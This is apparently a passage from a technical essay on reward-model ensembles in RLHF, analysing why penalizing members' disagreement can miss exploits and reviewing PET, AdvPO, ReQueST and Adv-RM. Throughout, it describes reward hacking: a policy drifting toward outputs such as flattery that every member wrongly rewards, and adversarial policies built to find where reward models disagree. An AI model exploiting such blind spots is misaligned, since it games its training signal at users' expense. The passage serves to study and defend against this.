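For a linear reward model, the second and third steps can be proved. As with several heads on one shared model, member $i$ scores an output as $r_i(y) = w_i \cdot \phi(y)$, with fixed features $\phi(y)$. For a labeled pair whose features differ by $\delta = \phi(y_w) - \phi(y_l)$, the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss is

$$\nabla_{w} L = -\big(1 - \sigma(w \cdot \delta)\big)\,\delta,$$

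which is a multiple of $\delta$. Now add a diversity term that depends on the members' scores for some unlabeled inputs $u$. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to $w_i$ is a weighted sum of the vectors $\phi(u)$. Gradient descent only ever adds up such steps. So if $S$ is the space spanned by all the $\delta$ and $\phi(u)$, training can change $w_i$ only within $S$.

Split the features of a new output into a part inside $S$ and a part orthogonal to it, $\phi = \phi_S + \phi_\perp$. With $w_i^{0}$ for the member's starting weights,

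$$r_i(y) = w_i \cdot \phi_S(y) + w_i^{0} \cdot \phi_\perp(y).$$

If all members start from the same weights $w^0$, the second term is the same for all of them and adds nothing to their disagreement, even with a stronger diversity term. If the true weights are $w^*$, the second term is wrong by $(w^0 - w^*) \cdot \phi_\perp(y)$, and this error can grow without limit as the output moves further from the data.

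The core of this argument appears in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* by Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022). They show that gradient updates to the first layer of a two-layer linear network leave it unchanged in directions orthogonal to the training inputs. *GradOrth* (2023) states the same property for any fully connected layer, relative to the inputs that layer receives. Neither paper concerns disagreement among reward models, but extending the result to that case requires only the chain-rule step above.

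The result assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, a common optimizer that rescales the step for each weight separately, can move the weights out of the span, although it also does not change a weight whose feature is always zero. The result also covers only diversity terms computed from scores, such as those of DivDis and D-BAT. The weight-based term of Zhai and colleagues can separate members along directions in which no input has a component.

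### An exploit that two members share

Suppose an output has three features: quality, length and a third trait, such as flattery of the user. The true weights are $(1, 0, -0.5)$, so length is irrelevant and the third trait lowers the true reward. The labeled outputs vary only in quality, while the unlabeled inputs vary in quality and length. The third trait is zero in both sets.

Two members start from the same weights, including a weight of 0.3 on the third trait. The labels bring both members' weight on quality to 1. The diversity term pushes their weights on length apart, to 0.5 and −0.5. Nothing changes the third weight, so the members end training with weights $(1, 0.5, 0.3)$ and $(1, -0.5, 0.3)$.

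| Output (quality, length, third trait) | Member 1 | Member 2 | Disagreement | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 4, 0) | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 10) | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

The engineered disagreement works as intended on the second output, a padded answer. Member 1 overrates it, but member 2 gives it a low score, so the minimum rule returns −1. The third output is the exploit, with a true value of −4. Both members score it 4, so the mean, the minimum and the variance rule all return 4 and rank it above the ordinary output, which gets 1.

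Once the policy produces any of the third trait, ordinary training can increase it step by step to such an extreme. An output with one unit of the trait, $(1, 0, 1)$, already scores 1.3, and each further unit adds 0.3.

### What a penalty on disagreement selects for

So far the members' agreement has been bad luck: the policy went somewhere they had not been separated. A penalty on disagreement makes that more likely. In the example, for an output with quality $q$, length $l$ and third trait $t$, the variance rule gives

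$$R_{\text{var}} = q + 0.3\,t - \tfrac{\lambda}{4}\,l^2.$$

The penalty discourages any change in length and leaves the third trait with its full reward.

Suppose the policy can move a total distance of 10 from $(1, 0, 0)$ by changing length and the third trait. Against member 1 alone, the best move is mostly toward length, to about $(1, 8.6, 5.1)$, with a true value of −1.6. Against the two members together, under any of the three aggregation rules, the best move is to $(1, 0, 10)$, with a true value of −4. The ensemble does worse than member 1 alone because it blocks a harmless exploit and sends all the optimization into a harmful one. The ensemble would compare better if extra length lowered the true value, but the redirection does not depend on the choice of numbers, because traits the members dispute lose reward while traits they were never trained to dispute keep it.

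In industrial control, *A cGAN Ensemble-based Uncertainty-aware Surrogate Model for Offline Model-based Optimization* (2022) uses an ensemble to predict how a process will respond to untried settings. It concludes that penalizing disagreement among the ensemble's members cannot by itself prevent overestimated rewards for inputs far enough from the historical data. For language models, Afrin and Shihab likewise attribute what search can exploit to the part of the error that remains after averaging, which disagreement does not measure.

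Many exploits do cause reward models to disagree, and a penalty on disagreement should remove those. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes policies that quickly find responses which fool some members of an ensemble but not all, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models' rankings diverged as reinforcement learning went on. But neither experiment penalized the policy for disagreement. In the first, the policy maximized the members' mean score, and in the second, a single reward model supplied the reward. The results therefore don't show which exploits a penalized policy would find instead.

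*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* shows that the link between disagreement and quality depends heavily on what the policy is searching for. Its two reward models differed only in random seed. On ordinary outputs, their disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold reward (−0.05). On outputs from a policy trained to produce disagreement, the correlation was −0.70. Disagreement was a good sign of poor quality in those outputs, but a policy penalized for disagreement searches for outputs on which the models agree.

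Jain and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. In one variant of their method, they start from random inputs, take one gradient step toward lower variance, and train the members to differ there. They are thus searching for inputs where the members agree, as a penalized policy would. But they applied this variant only to continuous inputs, where such a step makes sense, and a single step is a much weaker search than a full run of reinforcement learning.

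### Random starting heads

The exact agreement in the linear case required members to start with the same weights. Reward models usually start with randomly initialized heads, so the term $w_i^0 \cdot \phi_\perp(y)$ in the formula above differs between members, and their disagreement grows as an output moves away from the data.

There is evidence that such differences survive training. The ten heads in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* had only 20,480 trainable parameters in total, yet they disagreed about chat, safety and reasoning answers by more than constant offsets could explain. *RewardUQ* protects this kind of diversity by penalizing the squared distance between each head's weights and their random starting values.

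Random starting weights alone do not always produce enough disagreement. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an ensemble of small networks with different starting weights learned from eleven points on a line, ten with the value 0 and the last with the value 5. The networks fitted the points exactly, and the ensemble showed almost no uncertainty anywhere. One remedy in the paper is the same kind of penalty as in *RewardUQ*. Another is to add a fixed random network to each member. Training can cancel that network's effect at the data points, but nothing pushes it to do so elsewhere.

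The size of the random differences also matters. In the three-feature example, suppose each member's third weight starts at 0.3 plus its own normally distributed offset. The minimum rule ranks the exploit below the ordinary output only if at least one member's third weight is negative. If the offsets have a standard deviation of 0.3, a five-member ensemble has a 58 percent chance of including such a member; at 0.1, the chance is below 1 percent.

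This reply is a good defense of the warning from disagreement when the random differences among the members are about as large as the error they share. It is a much weaker defense if that error comes from the features that the heads take as input.

### Features that change

Neural reward models are not linear in fixed features, and the two-layer network of Kumar and colleagues illustrates how this affects disagreement. Its first layer is $B$, and member $i$'s head is $v_i$. For an input $u$ orthogonal to all the training inputs, training leaves the first layer's output at its pretrained value $B_0 u$ but changes the head. Member $i$'s score is then $v_i^{\top} B_0 u$, so members with different heads can disagree about $u$ even if they started out identical.

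So exact agreement is a special case, and it is even rarer when the data vary in every direction of the feature space, as they easily can with thousands of examples and only a hundred features. The remaining difference is one of degree. In linear regression with uncorrelated features, gradient descent learns a feature's weight at a rate proportional to the feature's mean square. If a trait has size 1 in one example out of 10,000 and is absent from the rest, training adjusts its weight 10,000 times more slowly than that of a feature with mean square 1, which leaves the weight nearly as unchanged as if the trait were absent from all the examples.

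Pretrained features are also a more realistic source of the 0.3 in the example. Suppose the base model represents one unit of flattery much as it represents 0.3 units of quality. The labels force every head to put a weight of 1 on quality, so every head will make the same error of rewarding flattery at 0.3, whatever its random start and without having to learn it.

Fine-tuning the whole network could correct such a representation, but mainly where there is training data. Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with training only a new head across ten image datasets. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on familiar images (85 percent against 83) but less accurate on unfamiliar ones (59 percent against 66). It also changed the features of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. Reward models whose features change during training could therefore still disagree on outputs outside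 the data, but this doesn't ensure that they will disagree on the exploits.

### Staying near familiar outputs

A KL penalty doesn't change the members' scores, but it limits how far the policy can move from the reference model. Suppose the reference model produces outputs like the exploit $(1, 0, 10)$ a million times less often than ordinary ones like $(1, 0, 0)$. The members score them 4 and 1, so the optimal policy under the penalty multiplies the exploit's probability relative to the ordinary output by $e^{3/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ this is a factor of 20, and the exploit remains negligible. Below $\beta \approx 0.22$ the exploit becomes more likely than the ordinary output, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it is ten million times more likely.

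A strong enough penalty therefore prevents harm from errors that the members' disagreement misses. But it also holds back real improvements, because it depends only on how much an output's probability has changed. Gleave and Irving expect this drawback to matter most for tasks unlike anything in pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues add that a policy can stay near the reference model and still be far from the labeled data, because the outputs that annotators compared generally came from another model. In their experiments, the penalty and the ensemble complemented each other.

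Zhai and colleagues point to a weakness in the penalty on single outputs. For a sampled output, the penalty is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is negative when the policy gives that output less probability than the reference model does. If training has halved the probability of a poor answer and the policy samples it anyway, the penalty is $-0.69\beta$, a small bonus that does nothing to offset a mistakenly high score. *Pessimism's Paradox* reports that more conservative offline training of reasoning models amplified reward hacking when online training followed.

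### Measuring distance from the data

Another response accepts most of the argument and changes what the uncertainty estimate measures. De Mathelin and colleagues learn a distribution over a network's weights and make it as wide as the training loss allows. For linear regression, the best spread $\tau_k$ for the weight on feature $k$ satisfies

$$\tau_k^2 = \frac{\lambda}{a_k^2},$$

where $a_k$ is the feature's root-mean-square size in the training data and $\lambda$ is the weight on diversity. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a feature of size 1 gets a spread of 0.1, and a trait of size 0.01 gets a spread of 10. The members then differ most about whatever the data showed least, the reverse of what gradient descent from a common start produces. In a large benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs, this method ranked among the best three in every configuration, against more than thirty competitors.

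Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, do without members altogether. They take the last-layer features $e$ of a single reward model and compute

$$U = b\,\sqrt{e^{\top} M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_j e_j e_j^{\top},$$

where the sum runs over the labeled outputs and $b$ sets the scale. In the three-feature example, let $\lambda = 1$ and let the squared quality values in the labeled data add up to 1,000. The ordinary output $(1, 0, 0)$ gets an uncertainty of $0.03b$, and the exploit gets $10b$.

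Both methods would flag the exploit that the two members missed. But they would give the same warning if the third trait were beneficial, so a policy that avoids uncertainty would give up good uses of the trait along with bad ones. Both methods also depend on the base model's features. If the base model represents ten units of flattery as three units of quality, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives the exploit the same uncertainty as an answer of quality 4, which is only $0.13b$.

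## The case for training members to disagree on the policy's own outputs

If built-in disagreement fails because developers cannot predict what the policy will write, they can instead train the members to disagree on the policy's actual outputs. These outputs are available as soon as policy training begins, and sampling them takes little compute. Developers can repeat the members' training when the policy changes.

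The D-BAT experiments on images lend some indirect support to training members to disagree on the policy's own outputs. On all five datasets, training the second model to disagree on inputs from the test distribution gave a larger gain than training it to disagree on substitute inputs. But the test images were fixed, whereas a policy's outputs change in response to the reward.

### The loop

The proposal amounts to a short algorithm:

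1. Fit $k$ members to the labeled pairs, and start the policy at the reference model.
2. Optimize the policy against the members' aggregate reward for a limited number of steps.
3. Sample outputs from the policy as it now stands.
4. Update the members so that they still fit the labels but differ on the new samples.
5. Resume optimizing the policy with the updated members and a pessimistic aggregation rule, then return to step 3.

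Step 4 could minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} L(r_i)\;-\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\min\{s(x,y),\,c\}\big],$$

where $L$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on the labeled pairs, $s$ is the members' disagreement and $\alpha$ is the weight on diversity. The cap $c$ is there because the labels put no limit on how far apart the members can drift on an unfamiliar trait. Each member's score for a reference output should also come off its score for $y$ before the spread is computed. Otherwise the members could satisfy the diversity term just by shifting the constants that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves free.

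This loop uses no new labels. Iterated RLHF also retrains reward models on the policy's latest outputs, but only after people have judged those outputs.

For step 5, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* offers an alternative to the minimum, which is to scale the KL penalty for each output by the variance of its scores. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\bar r(x,y)}{\beta\, s^2(x,y)}\right).$$

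In a simulated choice among three options with noisy reward estimates, a policy that ignored the variance did worse than choosing at random in 39 percent of runs, compared with 0.15 percent for a policy that included it. But when the members agree on an exploit, $s^2$ approaches zero, the penalty disappears, and the exploit dominates the policy if its score is positive. The loop is meant to raise $s^2$ on these outputs.

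### The three-feature example after one round

In the earlier example, each output had a quality, a length and a third trait such as flattery, with true weights $(1, 0, -0.5)$. Two members learned the weights $(1, 0.5, 0.3)$ and $(1, -0.5, 0.3)$. The policy found the exploit $(1, 0, 10)$, which both members scored at 4.

The developer samples that exploit and trains the members to differ on it. The labels keep both quality weights at 1, but the third trait is absent from the labeled data, so training can push the third weights apart. A tiny initial difference determines which one rises and which one falls. With the spread capped at 6, the third weights stop at 0.9 and −0.3.

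| Output (quality, length, third trait) | Member 1 | Member 2 | Mean | Minimum | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 10) | 10 | −2 | 4 | −2 | −4 |
| (1, −7.7, 6.4) | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | −2.2 |

The exploit's mean score is still 4, because the members' scores moved by equal amounts in opposite directions, so a policy rewarded with the mean would keep producing it. Its minimum score drops to −2, below the ordinary output's 1, so a policy rewarded with the minimum stops producing it.

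This worked only because the members' third weights moved far enough apart. If they had moved by only 0.2 each way, to 0.5 and 0.1, the minimum would have been 2 and the exploit would still have won. Each weight has to move by more than 0.3, the amount by which both members wrongly reward the trait, and a developer cannot determine that amount from the labels.

The last row of the table shows a further problem, which arises if length is measured relative to an ordinary answer and so can be negative. A short, flattering answer then raises both members' scores, because member 1 rewards the flattery more than it penalizes the brevity, and member 2 rewards the brevity more than it penalizes the flattery. This answer now has the highest minimum score of all outputs within a distance of 10. It is less harmful than the old exploit (−2.2 against −4), but the members agree on it completely.

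A third member with weights $(1, 0.5, -0.3)$ would close this gap, since every change in length or the third trait would then lower at least one of the three scores. Ensuring this for $d$ unfamiliar traits takes at least $d+1$ members. Text has too many such traits for any ensemble of practical size, so the loop depends on retraining a few members to disagree on the policy's current outputs.

If the third trait were instead a helpful one, such as working through an example, with a true weight of +0.5, the output $(1, 0, 10)$ would be worth 6 instead of −4. The labeled data would be the same, since the trait never appears in them, and so would the members' starting weights and the samples. The members would therefore end up with the same weights, and the minimum rule would still give this excellent answer a score of −2 and reject it. This kind of disagreement identifies outputs whose value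 the labels leave open, whether those outputs are good or bad.

A single human comparison between $(1, 0, 10)$ and $(1, 0, 0)$ would tell the two cases apart.

### The worst reward function that fits the labels

Two or five members are a crude stand-in for something that can be defined exactly. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take the set $\mathcal{R}(D)$ of all reward functions that explain the labels almost as well as the best-fitting one. Writing $J(\pi; r)$ for the average score of policy $\pi$'s outputs under $r$, they choose

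$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}(D)}\Big(J(\pi;r)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}};r)\Big).$$

For each candidate policy, an imaginary adversary picks the reward function that makes the policy look worst while still fitting the labels. The developer keeps the policy that does best against this adversary. The adversary is stronger than the one in the formula from Hahami and colleagues, which could only reweight scores that the members had already given, because it can use functions that no member has learned.

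The formula includes a reference policy because comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Without it, the opponent could subtract a large constant from every score, which would lower every policy's score equally and not help the developer choose between them. The reference can be any known policy, but Zhan and colleagues recommend the one that generated one side of the labeled pairs.

The objective has an attractive safety property. If the true reward $r^*$ is in $\mathcal{R}(D)$, and the reference is one of the policies the developer could choose, then

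$$J(\hat\pi;r^*)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}};r^*)\;\ge\;\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}(D)}\big(J(\hat\pi;r)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}};r)\big)\;\ge\;0.$$

The first step holds because $r^*$ is one of the functions the opponent could have picked. The second holds because the reference policy scores exactly zero against itself, and $\hat\pi$ does at least as well. So the chosen policy is never truly worse than the reference, however unfamiliar its outputs. (As before, this fails if the annotators were wrong in a consistent way.)

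How much $\hat\pi$ improves on the reference depends on coverage. For any target policy, the upper bound on the gap between the target and $\hat\pi$ is proportional to $C/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of labeled pairs. To get $C$, take how far a reward function underrates the target relative to the reference, and divide it by the function's error on the labeled pairs. $C$ is the largest such ratio over all the reward functions considered. In the three-feature example, a function can be wrong about the third trait and still fit the labels perfectly. For a target policy that uses the trait well, $C$ is therefore infinite and the guarantee is empty, which is the same problem as the rejected good answer.

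Long outputs make coverage harder. If a target policy is twice as likely as the source of the labeled data to choose each token in a 100-token output, it is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, times as likely to produce the whole output. Zhan and colleagues prove that dependence on ratios for whole outputs is unavoidable without further assumptions about the reward. If the reward is assumed to be linear in a set of features, for example, the data need to cover only the directions of those features.

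The exact objective is also hard to compute. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the requirement to fit the labels with a penalty, so that the opponent minimizes the policy's relative score plus a multiple of its own loss on the labels. The loop also approximates the objective, but it does so by replacing the whole set with a few members and using the diversity term to push at least one of them to score the policy's current outputs low.

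The minimum rule differs slightly from this ideal because it can use a different member for each output, while the opponent must use one function for the whole policy. Suppose a policy produces outputs A and B equally often. One member scores them 3 and −1, and the other −1 and 3. The minimum rule gives −1 every time, but either member alone gives an average of 1. The loop with the minimum rule can therefore be too pessimistic, scoring a policy lower than any of its members does on average.

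*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the worst-case idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to the preference pairs without a separate reward model. The method takes the lowest of the rewards implied by several policies. It treats these rewards as independent estimates of the true reward and does not use policy outputs to make them disagree.

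### PET: one pessimistic reward model

Under the minimum rule, only the lowest score counts. When the loop raised one member's third weight to 0.9 and lowered the other's to −0.3, the increase did not help reject the exploit. A developer could instead train a single reward model to score the policy's outputs as low as the labels allow.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do this with a method called PET, for pessimistic reward fine-tuning. Its objective is

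$$\min_{r}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big(J(\pi;r)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}};r)\big)+\beta\,L_D(r),$$

where $L_D$ is the prediction loss on the labeled pairs and $\pi$ ranges over best-of-$n$ policies. Training a policy and a reward model against each other is notoriously unstable, and best-of-$n$ avoids much of the trouble. Among best-of-$n$ policies with the same base model and the same $n$, the one that selects with $r$ itself always gets the highest average score under $r$. The inner maximum therefore requires only sampling and sorting.

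PET starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and labeled pairs.
2. For each prompt, generate $n$ outputs and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
3. Generate one output from the reference policy.
4. Take a gradient step that lowers the score of the selected output relative to the reference output, while keeping the loss on the labeled pairs small.

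The gradient treats the selected output as fixed. This is valid because that output already maximizes the score, so a small change in it has no first-order effect on the score.

PET always trains on the outputs that the reward model currently ranks first, and these change as the reward model changes. In this respect PET follows the loop closely. After fine-tuning, the developer keeps the reward model fixed and optimizes a policy against it. Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee, similar to that of Zhan and colleagues, that best-of-$n$ selection with the pessimistic reward does nearly as well as any best-of-$n$ policy that the labeled data cover, provided the reward model can represent the true reward.

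They tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts, using 1-billion-parameter models for both policy and reward. A larger language model judged how often the policy's summary beat one written by a person. With best-of-64 selection, PET raised this win rate from 32.0 percent to 39.2. The gain was larger at $n=16$ (28.4 to 38.2) and smaller at $n=128$ (34.2 to 36.8). The win rate with the ordinary reward model never fell as $n$ grew, so best-of-$n$ was not visibly overoptimizing it. These gains are therefore stronger evidence that PET produces a better reward model than that it resists exploits.

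The PPO runs test that resistance more directly. Each cell gives the win rate in percent, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 (9.2) | 7.2 (192.6) |
| PET | 36.0 (11.6) | 40.8 (114.0) |

Without the KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward collapsed, but the one trained on the PET reward did not. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of at most 3.2 from its base policy, so the pessimism learned near the base policy still worked after the policy had moved very far away. However, the policy trained on the ordinary reward with a KL penalty had already reached 40.2. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred the PET policy's summaries to that policy's 57.2 percent of the time. This is some improvement, but on this task PET mostly served the same purpose as the KL penalty. Using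 both was worse than using either alone.

The true reward was known in a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone. The PET policy scored 98.3, against 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0 for DPO. Xu and colleagues report a mean of 96.1 for PET over two random seeds, so the second run scored about 93.9, below DPO.

PET also provides evidence about the shortcut that threatened D-BAT, in which a model just learns to recognize the unlabeled inputs. A reward model that gave low scores to anything in the policy's style would hold the policy near the reference model, as a KL penalty does, but with more compute. The PET policy's divergence of 114 suggests that this did not happen. Xu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning left the loss on the labeled pairs about as low as before, so the labels did leave room to lower the scores of the policy's outputs.

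PET does all this with a single reward model, which makes it appealing but limits it as evidence about disagreement. A single model has no members to disagree, so when the labels don't settle how good an output is, PET gives the output a low score without signaling the uncertainty.

### AdvPO: uncertainty without members

The loop retrains its members to find out how much reward models that fit the labels can disagree on the policy's current outputs. For a model whose score is linear in its last-layer features, the formula from Zhang and colleagues, $U = b\sqrt{e^{\top}M^{-1}e}$, measures this directly by comparing an output's features $e$ with a summary $M$ of the labeled outputs' features. It requires no retraining and no members trained to disagree.

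Their method for using it, AdvPO (adversarial policy optimization), is a direct version of the worst-case objective. The opponent may choose any last-layer weights $w$ within a certain distance of the fitted weights $\hat w$, and this region plays the part of $\mathcal{R}(D)$. It is narrow in directions that the labeled outputs cover well and wide in the others. Let $g$ be the average features of the policy's outputs minus the average features of a set of reference responses. The opponent's best choice then has a closed form, and apart from the KL penalty the policy maximizes

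$$\hat w^{\top} g\;-\;b\,\sqrt{g^{\top}M^{-1}g}.$$

The first part is the policy's estimated advantage over the references, and the second is how much the opponent can subtract from it. In the three-feature example with the earlier numbers, moving from the ordinary output to the exploit gives $g=(0,0,10)$, an estimated gain of 3 and a deduction of $10b$. AdvPO rejects the exploit when $b$ is above 0.3, the same threshold that the two members' weights had to pass.

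Because the formula uses average features, the opponent must choose one set of weights for the whole policy. If half of a policy's outputs have ten units more of an unfamiliar trait than the references and half have ten units less, $g$ is zero in that direction and the deduction disappears. This is correct for a linear reward, since the two halves cancel whatever the trait's true weight. A separate penalty on each output would penalize both halves, and Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less conservative than this approach.

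The AdvPO paper first tested its uncertainty estimate, $U$, using a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy, with 30 percent of the labels deliberately wrong. During PPO without a KL penalty, $U$ rose along with the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. The spread among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, whose combined size was chosen to match the proxy's, tracked the gap less well and did not rise steadily with it on summaries. Using five of these models did not fix that. When AdvPO trained the policy, overoptimization largely disappeared and the uncertainty of the outputs stayed level.

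In a second set of experiments, the reward models learned from human preferences. GPT-4 compared AdvPO's answers with those of other methods on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 posts to summarize, and three people settled the cases where the result was a tie or depended on the order of the answers. The table gives AdvPO's wins, ties and losses in percent.

| Opponent | Dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
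| Ordinary PPO | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Same uncertainty, penalty on each output | 36.0 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| Three 3-billion-parameter members | 43.0 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
| Five LoRA members | 65.5 / 15.5 / 19.0 | 84 / 0 / 16 |

AdvPO won every comparison. But on summaries, its margin over PPO fell from 57 points to 16 once PPO also had the reference responses, so much of that advantage may come from good references rather than pessimism. Its wide margin over the LoRA ensemble is hard to read as a defeat for engineered disagreement. Zhang and colleagues built one LoRA ensemble with the diversity term of Zhai and colleagues and another that varied only the seeds, then reported whichever did better on each dataset. The table does not separate the two, and neither version trained its members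 to disagree on policy outputs.

Eisenstein and colleagues had called for uncertainty estimates that represent the shift away from the labeled data, and AdvPO provides one. Its weak point is that it relies on features the opponent cannot change. *RewardUQ* compared a closely related formula with ensembles of scoring heads, ensembles of LoRA modules and a method based on random dropout. The formula had the highest combined score for accuracy and confidence in most settings, but only when its features came from a model already tuned as a reward model. With features from a general language model, it scored lower than the methods that fine-tune the underlying network. The comparison did not include reinforcement learning, so it does not show which estimate remains most reliable under an optimizing policy.

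The two formulas also build $M$ differently, which could matter for exploits. AdvPO uses the features of individual outputs, while the version in *RewardUQ* uses the difference between the features of the two outputs in each pair. Suppose both outputs in all of 1,000 labeled pairs have one unit of politeness. Politeness cancels in every pair, so the comparisons contain no information about whether it is good. Yet AdvPO's matrix includes all 2,000 polite outputs and, with $\lambda=1$, gives ten additional units an uncertainty of only $0.22b$. A matrix of differences would give $10b$. The members in the loop could also disagree here, since the Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain how they score politeness.

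### The missing experiment

A literature search found no experiment that applies a diversity loss to policy outputs in a reward-model ensemble. One may exist, but for now the evidence for the loop comes from methods that share some of its parts.

*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) retrains an ensemble of reward models as a flight policy learns. Before each retraining, it tests every member on the newest human preferences and reinitializes the worst, partly to keep the members diverse. But it has no loss that trains them to disagree on the policy's behavior. It also rewards disagreement rather than penalizing it, which draws the policy toward behavior the ensemble is uncertain about so that people can judge it.

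*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) updates an ensemble of scoring heads each round on the preferences accumulated so far. It keeps the heads diverse with the same kind of penalty as *RewardUQ*, which acts on the heads' weights and not on their scores for particular outputs. The method uses the ensemble to generate preference data efficiently, not to compute a pessimistic reward. Asking people about disputed outputs would supply the human judgments the loop lacks, but Gleave and Irving, according to Afrin and Shihab, found that choosing comparisons by ensemble uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random.

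*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* trains on outputs that a policy has found, but that policy is a separate, adversarial one. Wang and colleagues also warn in their survey that policies and evaluators adapting to each other often end up with the same blind spots, and the short, flattering answer is a small example of this.

A fair test of the loop would compare three ensembles of equal size trained from the same base model: one with the diversity term applied to fresh policy outputs, one with the term applied to a fixed set of unlabeled inputs, and one without the term. All three would use the minimum rule and the same amount of policy training, and a gold reward would score the outputs at equal KL divergence. PET should be a fourth arm, because if one pessimistic reward model does as well as the loop, the extra members add computation without improving the results.

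## The case for searching for exploits with an adversarial policy

The loop trains the reward models to disagree on an exploit only after the policy has begun to produce it. A developer could start earlier by training a separate, adversarial policy to find outputs on which the reward models disagree. This policy would be rewarded for the disagreement that the original policy is penalized for.

A second optimized policy can find outputs too rare to turn up in samples from the reference model. It also produces concrete outputs that someone can label, which can settle whether a disputed trait is good or bad.

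### Asking people about disputed behavior

The idea is older than its use on language models. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, applied it to agents in small simulated worlds. Their method, ReQueST, first learns from recorded exploration how a world responds to actions. It then composes imagined sequences of states and actions, called trajectories. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and an ensemble of classifiers learns from the labels. To choose a trajectory $\tau$, ReQueST maximizes

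$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's likelihood under the learned model of the world and $J$ estimates how useful its labels would be.

One choice of $J$ is the ensemble's disagreement, measured as the average KL divergence between each member's class probabilities and the ensemble's mean. Three other choices favor trajectories with high predicted reward, with low predicted reward, or far from anything already labeled. ReQueST uses all four and retrains the ensemble after each batch of labels. (In the experiments, a program that knew the true reward stood in for the person.)

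In one navigation task, the agent started in one corner of a square during training and in the opposite corner, close to a trap, at test time. A baseline method collected labels on the behavior of a policy that maximized the current reward model. That policy rarely went near the trap in training, so the reward model learned nothing about it, and the final agent failed 75 percent of the time. ReQueST could get labels on the trap without sending an agent there. Its reward model recognized every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

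The result favors searching for exploits in advance over waiting for the policy to find them, at least when deployment differs from training. It is weaker evidence for searching for disagreement in particular, because disagreement was only one of the four objectives. Reddy and colleagues included the search for novelty partly because an ensemble's uncertainty estimates are inaccurate early in training.

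The researchers also had to decide how realistic the imagined behavior should be. With $\lambda = 0$, the search can propose trajectories that would never occur in the environment. Allowing such trajectories was necessary in the navigation task, but in a car-racing game the best results came from allowing only feasible ones.

### How Adv-RM works

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* describes a method for language models, Adv-RM, that does without the person. It uses two reward models, a target $R_1$ and a second model $R_2$, with scores normalized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The adversarial policy learns by reinforcement learning from the reward

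$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases} R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x),\\[2pt] R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the starting model's outputs on the same prompt. The constant $C$ is large enough that an output below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it. So the policy first has to produce outputs that score above the threshold. After that, it increases its reward mostly by lowering the second model's score, because $\lambda$ is between 8 and 12.

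The heavy weight on the second model keeps the search from favoring outputs that both models rate highly just because the gap between their scores is wide. Suppose the target gives output A a score of 4 and the second model gives it 2, while output B gets 1 and −0.5. The gap is wider for A, but both models rate A highly. With $\lambda = 10$, the search objective is −16 for A and 6 for B, so the search moves toward B, which the target rates above average and the second model rates below average.

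The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Train the adversarial policy, starting from the language model that RLHF will start from, and collect the outputs it produces along the way.
2. Keep an output only if the target scores it above the threshold and $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average on ordinary outputs.
3. Pair each surviving output with an ordinary output for the same prompt that the target rates above average, and record the ordinary one as preferred.
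4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Attack the new reward model in the same way, and stop when the attack no longer succeeds.

A thousand pairs can matter because the Bradley–Terry loss gives larger gradients to pairs the model ranks wrongly. If the model in training scores an exploit 2 points above the ordinary output, that pair's gradient is about seven times as large as that of a pair it already ranks correctly by 2 points.

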